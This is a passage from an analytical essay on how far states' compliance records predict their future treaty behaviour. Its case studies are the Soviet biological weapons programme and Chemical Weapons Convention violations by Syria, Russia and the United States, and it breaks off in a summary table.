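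That edition also added a long section on the unilateral promises that the American and Soviet (later Russian) presidents made in 1991 and 1992 to reduce short-range nuclear weapons. These promises were never treaties and included no verification. The Federation thought the administration had included them to show that Russia could not be trusted with New START, a treaty Russia was complying with. The section left out the American plan for a new sea-launched nuclear missile, which the Federation thought contradicted the American promise. Six years later, DiNanno cited "serial Russian violations" among the reasons for replacing New START with a different kind of agreement.

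Conservatives have complained of the opposite bias. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* objected that the government's 2012 compliance report was about a third as long as the 2005 one and reflected the Obama administration's policy preferences. It also accused American governments of having long ignored or tolerated violations, especially by Russia.

Both criticisms could be right about different administrations, so a finding that went against what an administration wanted deserves more trust than an accusation that supported a decision already under way. The Obama administration wanted arms control with Russia, yet in 2014 it accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. The Trump administration disliked New START, yet in 2020 it found Russia in compliance. A finding is also more credible when critics agree with it, and the Federation accepted that Russia had probably broken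 the INF Treaty.

Russia rejects the American record. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said in 2021 that the report lacked conclusive evidence and suppressed Washington's own "imperfect compliance", and she called it "information noise". In 2022 Russia in turn alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine, but the UN Security Council voted down its proposal for an investigation, with only China joining Russia in favour. A Russian record of compliance would differ greatly from the American one and would be no more neutral.

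### Why known violations undercount real ones

Even an impartial report can list only the violations that somebody has found. Suppose that 20 of 100 states in similar circumstances are cheating, and that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If the inspectors have a 10% chance of catching each cheat, they will catch two on average. That leaves 98 states with clean records, 18 of which are cheating, so the chance that a state with a clean record is cheating is still about 18%. If the inspectors have an 80% chance of catching each cheat, they will catch 16 on average, leaving four cheats among 84 states with clean records, or about 5%.

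In this example, the same number of states cheat under each treaty, but the better inspected treaty has 16 known violators and the other has two. Comparing treaties, or states under different treaties, by their known violations can therefore make the poorly inspected ones look more compliant.

A longer clean record is stronger evidence of compliance only if each year brings a new chance of detecting violations. If that chance were 10% a year, ten clean years would lower the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 20% to about 8%. But if a state has hidden its programme where inspectors never go, as Iraq did before 1991, more clean years provide no further evidence that it is complying.

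Weak detection also makes accusations less reliable. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 2% of honest states. If they catch 80% of violators, an accused state is guilty about 91% of the time, but if they catch only 10%, the figure falls to 56%. The alleged Chinese test poses this problem. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the head of the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected "two very small seismic events" near China's test site. Both appear to fall below the equivalent of 500 tons of explosive, the level at which the network is meant to recognise a nuclear blast, so the network can neither confirm nor rule out the American charge.

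North Korea shows how much good inspection can add to a state's own declaration. It told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes how inspectors checked this by taking samples from the equipment and the waste. Americium forms as plutonium decays, and the mix of the two showed that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kg. North Korea refused access to two waste sites where inspectors could have settled the question, and in April 1993 the agency referred the case to the Security Council.

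North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so a government that cares mainly about prevention may not accept the article's view that such exposure is a success for the NPT. That view is more useful for interpreting compliance records, because a treaty that has exposed several violators may be working better than one that has exposed none.

Many arms control agreements make no provision for checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their means of oversight, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a procedure for consultation. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and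 it counts every agreement equally, whether it concerned a few warships or thousands of warheads. States can also monitor each other with satellites and spies when a treaty makes no provision for it, but for a large share of past agreements, a clean record may mean only that nobody was able to check.

Governments sometimes keep quiet about violations they find. Publishing the evidence can reveal an intelligence source. The IAEA promises strict confidentiality partly so that states will share what they know. Exposure can also frighten a neighbour into starting its own weapons programme, and it can lead other treaty members to conclude that cheating is common and carries little shame. Kaplow's finding that NPT members respond to each other's violations suggests that worrying about these effects is reasonable.

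A government that expects to reverse a violation has good reason to publicise it, since publicity brings allies and pressure. If it thinks the violator will not back down and that others may follow, it may prefer silence. Declassified American documents show that US leaders tended to share what they knew about other countries' nuclear programmes when they thought they could stop them, and to conceal it when they thought it was too late and feared that others would react by seeking weapons too.

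If governments publicise the violations they expect to reverse and hide some of the ones they don't, the known cases will make cheating look easier to correct than it is. Late reporting also makes compliance look better than it was. Russia was flight-testing its banned missile from 2008, but the American reports of 2010 to 2013 stated that no INF Treaty issues had come up, and the accusation became public only in 2014.

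## Case study: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a much larger violation than the banned missile, and it stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and ran the programme illegally for the whole of its membership. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest ever undertaken. Outsiders know about it mainly from defectors, interviews with former staff and a few Kremlin papers, because Russia still keeps the programme's records closed.

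### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the plants. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty that would deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with Washington. Together they removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

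The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It allows a state to keep dangerous germs for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as testing a vaccine. The field is dual-use, meaning permitted and forbidden work look alike. The US Defense Intelligence Agency later called the two kinds of disease research "virtually indistinguishable", because a public health laboratory and a weapons laboratory may both study how virulent a germ is or how it behaves in the air. A member that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

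### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision less exactly, to between 1969 and 1971. Zilinskas also wrote the standard history of the programme with Leitenberg (2012). A top secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that reported to a directorate of the Defence Ministry. The country already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs and animal feed, so new laboratories and fermentation plants had a plausible peaceful purpose.

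Biopreparat was supposed to use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs that resisted antibiotics and evaded vaccines. The programme weaponised anthrax, plague, smallpox, the Marburg virus and several livestock diseases. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, although its stockpiles still consisted of older, unmodified strains. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The delivery systems could not reach any of the mainland United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

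The number of staff is less certain. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. A CounterVortex blog article, *Biopreparat*, repeats a lower estimate of about 30,000 at Biopreparat and 10,000 at the Defence Ministry. The estimates may not conflict, because the larger one also covers other ministries and agencies. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

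### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Dozens of people who lived or worked downwind died over the next six weeks. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

News reached the West early in 1980, and the first press reports gave a death toll of a thousand. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found possible corroboration, according to the National Security Archive. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) reported a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, partly because so many victims implied more anthrax than any peaceful work would need.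 The State Department dissented in part, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied on 20 March 1980, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives the text. The ministry said that people had fallen ill from eating uninspected meat, that the Soviet Union strictly fulfilled the convention, and that the American question was an invented pretext to "cast a shadow" on it during its first review conference.

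This story remained credible for years. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. Some of the American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They gathered it in 1992 and 1993, when Russia let them work in the city.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found a pattern of cases that bad meat would not have produced. They used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a government list of 68 dead whose families had received compensation. They left out three people on the list whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which made 66 deaths, and they also found 11 survivors. They could trace both the home and the workplace of 66 patients,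 living and dead. Of these, 60 had lived, worked or attended military reserve classes in a narrow strip running about 4 km south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month. Five of the 60 lived and worked elsewhere and had entered the strip only for the reserve classes, which began on the morning of 2 April.

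The study established where the spores came from but could not show what the compound was making. It estimated that the escape could have involved anything from a few milligrams of spores to nearly a gram. The number of victims was therefore weak evidence of a large stock, and the American committee's conclusion, though correct, rested partly on that evidence. Zilinskas describes the compound as a factory for weapons agents and says that its production moved to Kazakhstan after the accident.

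### The defectors

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The convention had by then been in force for more than 14 years, but other governments had learned of the violation almost entirely through an accident and a defector rather than through the convention itself.

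Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how the Kremlin responded. In December 1989 officials decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed that Moscow say it was investigating the outbreak and exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Fifteen years of denials had made it harder to tell the truth, which is one way a first breach can lead to others.

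On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between then and July 1991 when senior British and American figures, including President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme, without success. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used talking points that read "We have no biological weapons". British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

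Accounts differ on how much Mikhail Gorbachev knew. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove he knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to Bush and Thatcher. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role unclear before May 1990, when a Politburo colleague sent him a selective account of the programme. Both writers describe officials lying to their own leaders as well as to foreigners.

A second Biopreparat official, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail.

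### Yeltsin and the trilateral talks

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991. Under American pressure, he admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, which had continued until March of that year. He banned the work in April. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists *Izvestiya*'s headline about the programme, "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived".

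Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme, but they kept their jobs. By September 1992, after more defections, Britain and the United States had concluded that the work was still going on. They pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to open its military biological sites to visitors.

Russia and Western countries hosted some visits to non-military sites in the following two years, but Russia never opened the military laboratories. The three main ones were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. He blames the Russian negotiators, who he says caused the talks to fail between 1993 and 1996, and Yeltsin, who ignored repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

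The BWC did not let anyone demand entry to suspected sites either. The American official Holum (1999) said in Moscow that it contained a strong prohibition but "no real enforcement mechanism". Its members were then negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed inspections. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The 1991 visits are some evidence that inspectors could catch cheats, since the visits raised suspicion even though the hosts managed them. But those visitors had Pasechnik's information about where to look, and ordinary inspectors might not have such help.

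Russia has since taken back Yeltsin's admission. Zilinskas says that since Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Moscow has maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The 2020 U.S. compliance report, which Ford quotes, said only that the United States could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted what it inherited from the Soviet programme. By 2025 the U.S. State Department was reporting that Russia had an active offensive programme.

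Little of the evidence for that finding is public. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both point to a 2012 essay in which Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in future, and to his defence minister's promise to carry out the essay's proposals. These statements suggest an interest in such weapons, but they do not show that a programme exists. The closed laboratories could contain a current programme or only the remains of the old one.

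### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet generals believed in the early 1970s that the United States was ahead in the nuclear arms race. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the military might have used biological weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against ports and airfields behind the front. Many named China as the target, because Soviet forces had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969 and could not match their numbers. None of the scientists had the clearance to see war plans, so these are informed guesses.

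In the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that commanders thought of closing it, so military need does not fully explain the timing of its revival. Zilinskas credits the revival mainly to two men. General Yefim Smirnov ran the programme and wanted to keep it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern biology. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the Defence Ministry, so few people other than those who gained from the programme knew about it and could have stopped it.

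Soviet leaders also expected to keep the programme secret, which Zilinskas counts among the reasons for the decision. It had a higher security classification than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. Signing the treaty also gave the Soviet Union a military advantage, since countries that thought it had no biological weapons would be less prepared for a biological attack.

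Many people in the programme also believed that the United States was cheating. The KGB told scientists in briefings that American work continued and that the Soviet Union had to match it. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

American deception may have encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

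Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about what Soviet leaders believed in 1970, when the false messages were arriving and the decision was being made. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended but that their agencies told others it was continuing. The false reports could well have helped Smirnov win over doubters. They are a poor explanation for why the Soviet programme continued for the next twenty years, because Soviet intelligence never found an American weapons site in that time.

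### Help, punishment and a veto

The managerial school's explanations do not fit the original decision. The treaty was vague about research, which made a breach hard for outsiders to prove, but no reading of it allowed factories that could make thousands of tons of agent. The Soviet Union had the money and skill to comply. Changed circumstances cannot explain the decision either, because the Soviet Union decided to expand the programme before it signed the treaty. In that respect the case differs from most of the broken alliances that Leeds studied.

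The managerial account fits the period after 1991 better. Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop but could not, or would not, make the military obey. American and European aid paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and it gave Western visitors enough access to confirm the change. Aid did not achieve this at the military laboratories. The civilian scientists had lost their funding and stood to gain from foreign partners, while the officers still had the Defence Ministry's backing.

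An enforcement theorist would have expected the cheating, since the Soviet military hoped to gain a lot, the risk of detection was low and the treaty specified no penalty. Even after the United States suspected a violation, it had few ways to respond. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Restoring the military balance, Iklé's minimal response, would have meant reviving germ weapons that the United States had given up because it saw little military use for them. By early 1980 it had also already used two of its main means of pressure, restricting grain sales and putting off ratification of SALT II, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

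In October 1980 Secretary of State Muskie proposed talks between technical experts and hinted at multilateral action under the convention, according to his *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*. The Soviet ambassador replied that the two sides had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in continuing. The United States never took the case to the Security Council.

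Western governments had more leverage a decade later, when Moscow needed their money and goodwill. Even then they pressed Gorbachev only in private, and Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, weeks after Pasechnik's defection. They were also dealing with German reunification and arms reductions, and Gorbachev was losing his grip on power. Pressure on Yeltsin produced an admission, a decree and a signature, but it could not make the military comply because he did not control it.

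### The forecast from 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union was not known to have violated any agreement on biological weapons. The only one it had joined was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans using such weapons in war but not possessing them. The Soviet government read the protocol as a ban on first use, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, so the biological weapons programme it had run since 1928 did not break the agreement.

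The Soviet Union's wider record of keeping agreements was mixed. Under Stalin, it had broken non-aggression pacts with Poland and Finland in 1939. It had mostly kept the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but such tests are very hard to hide. Neither fact was much help in predicting whether it would keep a secret laboratory, so an analyst who relied on the compliance record would have had little reason to change the forecast.

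Other evidence was more useful. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs if its enemies did so first. From 1949 Soviet officials accused the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea and elsewhere, and Leitenberg says they invented all of these charges. An analyst could therefore have known that Moscow took the weapons seriously and was willing to lie about them, and could have seen from the treaty's text that nobody would check compliance.

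The convention also required much more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. The United States had already abandoned its programme, and American and foreign reporters had watched the destruction of its weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to close a programme more than forty years old. In June 1975 the Soviet representative told the UN's disarmament committee that his country had no such weapons. Western governments that had found germ weapons to be of little military use probably assumed that Moscow agreed, and so underestimated how much it might gain by cheating.

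The Soviet compliance record would have been much more helpful in 1992. The old programme's laboratories, officers and secrecy were still in place, so a forecaster who considered them would have been right to doubt that Russia would open the military sites. A forecaster who looked only at the government might have expected a fresh start, because Russia had a new constitutional order and an elected president who had publicly admitted the violation.

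### What American officials inferred from Sverdlovsk

American officials soon connected the outbreak with other treaties. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written in March 1980, Earle (1980) described briefing congressional leaders and asking them for restraint until the government had studied the Soviet reply. By October Muskie was warning the Soviet ambassador that Sverdlovsk, along with a large Soviet nuclear test the month before, could affect arms control, particularly the ratification of SALT II. This was partly a warning about the Senate, where members might find it harder to vote for another Soviet treaty even if they did not believe that a state which hid anthrax would also hide missiles.

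The Reagan administration made a broader accusation in its 1984 compliance report, which charged the Soviet Union both with keeping an offensive germ weapons programme and with helping to produce and use toxins as weapons. The second charge rested largely on "yellow rain", a substance that refugees said aircraft had dropped on villages in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists later found that samples of it consisted mostly of bee droppings, and the charge has lacked credibility since. The evidence from Sverdlovsk for the first charge was much better, but the administration gave sceptics a reason to doubt both charges by combining them.

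Good behaviour was no safer a basis for predicting what Moscow would do elsewhere. In 1988, as relations improved, Moscow sent the UN data about some of its biological facilities and began to carry out a missile treaty with intrusive inspections. In a cable, the State Department called the data submission "a constructive action" but noted that American concerns remained. But Biopreparat was still at work, and Pasechnik defected the following year.

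According to a State Department history, the Sverdlovsk outbreak particularly affected the negotiations to ban chemical weapons, in which the Americans insisted that only on-site inspection could verify a ban and the Soviets refused to open their facilities. Moscow did not accept the principle of mandatory short-notice inspections until 1987.

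## Case study: violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The short-notice inspections that Moscow accepted in principle in 1987 became part of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The CWC lets its members check on each other in ways that the biological treaty never allowed, so much more is known about their behavior. Syria hid weapons from inspectors and used them on its own people. Russia destroyed the world's largest declared stock, and other governments then accused it of poisoning its opponents with nerve agents. The United States finished destroying its weapons eleven years late. All of this counts as noncompliance, but it supports very different forecasts of whether each state will keep future agreements.

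### Declarations, inspections and their limits

A state that joins the convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plants that made them. Inspectors from the OPCW visit the declared sites, compare what they find with the declaration, and watch the state destroy the weapons. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set quantities must also file declarations and admit inspectors. Rampling, speaking for Britain in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, called for restoring these industry inspections to 241 a year.

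Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends mainly on its purpose. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical counts if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

If a member suspects that another is hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state seems to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. An accuser has to worry that inspectors will arrive after the evidence is gone, and that the suspect will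 then cite their report as proof of innocence.

The OPCW's staff can't open an investigation on their own. In March 2026 the director-general described allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war as a serious concern, but said no government had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The staff also need the member states' permission to identify who carried out an attack, and the member states have set up a system for doing so only in Syria.

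Even with full access to declared sites, inspectors find it much easier to confirm that the weapons on a state's list exist than that the list is complete.

### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The Syrian government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. Syria had not joined the CWC, so the attack did not violate it.

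The United States threatened air strikes, and under American and Russian pressure President Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014 for destruction at sea and abroad. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all of these chemicals have been destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

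Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the OPCW's staff identified 26 problems with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved.

The attacks also continued. Sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed people in Douma a year later. The United States responded to each attack with air strikes. Russia used its UN Security Council veto in late 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. The OPCW's members, who have no veto, voted in June 2018 to create their own team to identify the perpetrators.

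A January 2026 report by the team describes the seventh incident it had investigated, an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team concluded that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder, which struck a system of caves and injured 35 people. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened, which is lower than the standard in a criminal trial. The Assad government and its ally Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons.

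In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the problems with its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state, as Newsday reported.

### What inspectors found after Assad

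Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. By June 2026 it had helped arrange 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Some of the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun and in an earlier attack at Ltamenah, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Inspectors also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, which calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

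In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had confirmed destroyed since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. Syria announced in November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. Nobody yet knows how much Assad kept. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israel bombed some of the sites after Assad fell.

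Libya also hid chemical weapons after joining the convention. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent, but after his fall in 2011 the new authorities found and declared artillery shells filled with mustard. In both countries, inspectors had been supervising the destruction of a declared stock for years, and the hidden weapons were found only after the government that hid them had fallen.

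An analyst who predicted in 2013 that Syria would cheat on the convention would have been right. Syria had concealed a nuclear reactor from the IAEA, so its compliance record supported that prediction, but the record added little to the other evidence. Assad was fighting for survival, had recently used chemical weapons to kill a large number of people, and was joining the convention to avoid being bombed. Those facts would have been good reason to expect cheating even if Syria had kept every earlier treaty.

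Syria's past violations would have led to the wrong prediction after December 2024, because the new government cooperated. But this wasn't a demanding test of compliance. The weapons belonged to a defeated enemy, and exposing them discredited that enemy and helped Syria regain its voting rights in July 2026. How the government would treat a limit on weapons it wanted for itself is still unknown.

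The new government has also had problems. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the authorities not to move them. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard. The government opened an investigation. It has told the OPCW that it lacks the money and expertise to eliminate the old programme by itself, and the OPCW agrees.

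Many of the problems that the OPCW listed under Assad remained open under his successors, but for a different reason. Assad's government was hiding weapons, while the new one is struggling to find and destroy them. Foreign money and technicians can help with that work, but they could have done very little about Assad's concealment.

### Russia's declared stock and its undeclared agents

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world. It missed deadlines in 2007 and 2012 but finished destroying the declared stockpile in September 2017 under OPCW supervision. Other countries helped to pay for the destruction.

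Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent in nearby Amesbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and in December 2025 a British public inquiry found Russia responsible for Sturgess's death.

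In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to one. Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and went to prison, where he died in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained the toxin epibatidine. The OPCW's director-general said that epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX and that using it to kill would fall under the convention. He did not say whether the five governments were right about how Navalny died.

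Russia denies carrying out the poisonings of 2018 and 2020, and has sent the OPCW several diplomatic notes about the 2020 accusation. It also says it never had a Novichok programme, although Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, publicly described one in the 1990s.

The evidence from Ukraine concerns a less deadly chemical, the common tear gas CS. The OPCW has made three visits at Ukraine's request, and its reports confirm CS in several samples from the battlefield. CS is used to disperse crowds, but in battle it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into artillery fire. In May 2024 the United States also accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

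The OPCW has no mandate to say who used the CS, so Ukraine carried out its own investigation with the organisation's help. In the resulting 79-page report, published in November 2026, Ukraine blames Russian troops for an attack in September 2024. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian chemical use (Ukrainian National News). That total comes from a party to the war, and outside experts have examined only a small part of the evidence.

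Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. Its envoy told RIA Novosti that Russia regularly gives the OPCW data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. Russia asked the OPCW to send experts in July 2025, and Russia and the OPCW were still discussing a visit in November 2026. The OPCW's director-general has said that the number of allegations against both countries is growing.

If the accusations against Russia are right, its compliance with the convention depended heavily on what inspectors could see. They could count the 40,000 tonnes of agent Russia declared and watch Russia destroy it. They have almost no chance of finding the tiny amount needed for an assassination, which a laboratory can easily make and hide. Russia's compliance where others could check was therefore a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, as it was when Russia kept to strategic nuclear limits while building a banned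 missile.

A forecaster in 2017 would have learned more from an event outside Russia's arms control record. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian intelligence officer, died in London after drinking tea that contained radioactive polonium. A British inquiry concluded in 2016 that Russia's security service had probably killed him with President Vladimir Putin's approval. The killing did not violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, because polonium kills by radiation. But it was evidence that Russia was willing to poison a defector in Britain, and Russia's destruction of old artillery shells could not show otherwise.

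### The late American stockpile

The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the second largest stock. The convention gave it until April 2007 to destroy them and allowed one extension, to 29 April 2012. By then the United States had destroyed about 90%. The rest was stored at army depots in Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky. According to the U.S. State Department, destruction of the declared stocks ended at Pueblo on 22 June 2023 and at Blue Grass on 7 July 2023.

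The army had incinerated most of the earlier weapons. People living near the two remaining depots feared toxic smoke and campaigned against incinerators, and Congress told the army to look for other methods. The army eventually built plants that neutralised the chemicals, but they took years to design, build and test. The Pueblo plant did not begin full operations until 2016, and the one at Blue Grass began in 2019.

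The United States' failure to destroy its chemical weapons by the deadline is usually attributed to a lack of capacity, which is how the managerial school explains much noncompliance. The country had enough money and chemists, but it did not find a legal method that local residents would accept in time. A government determined to meet the deadline could have started looking for one sooner or overridden the opposition. Still, a military motive for the delay is hard to find, because the weapons were old, the United States had disclosed their locations, and inspectors were watching them.

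Missing the deadline was a violation in the sense used here, since the obligation still applied. David Koplow, an American law professor, called it one in a 2013 article. Other members had expected the breach for years because the United States reported its own progress. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the United States, Russia and Libya continue past the deadline if they set completion dates and reported regularly.

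### What each breach helps to predict

| | What the state did | How others found out | What to expect from it under a new agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria under Assad | Hid weapons and used them | Attacks and samples, then documents and sites opened after the government fell | A false declaration if it thinks it needs the weapon |
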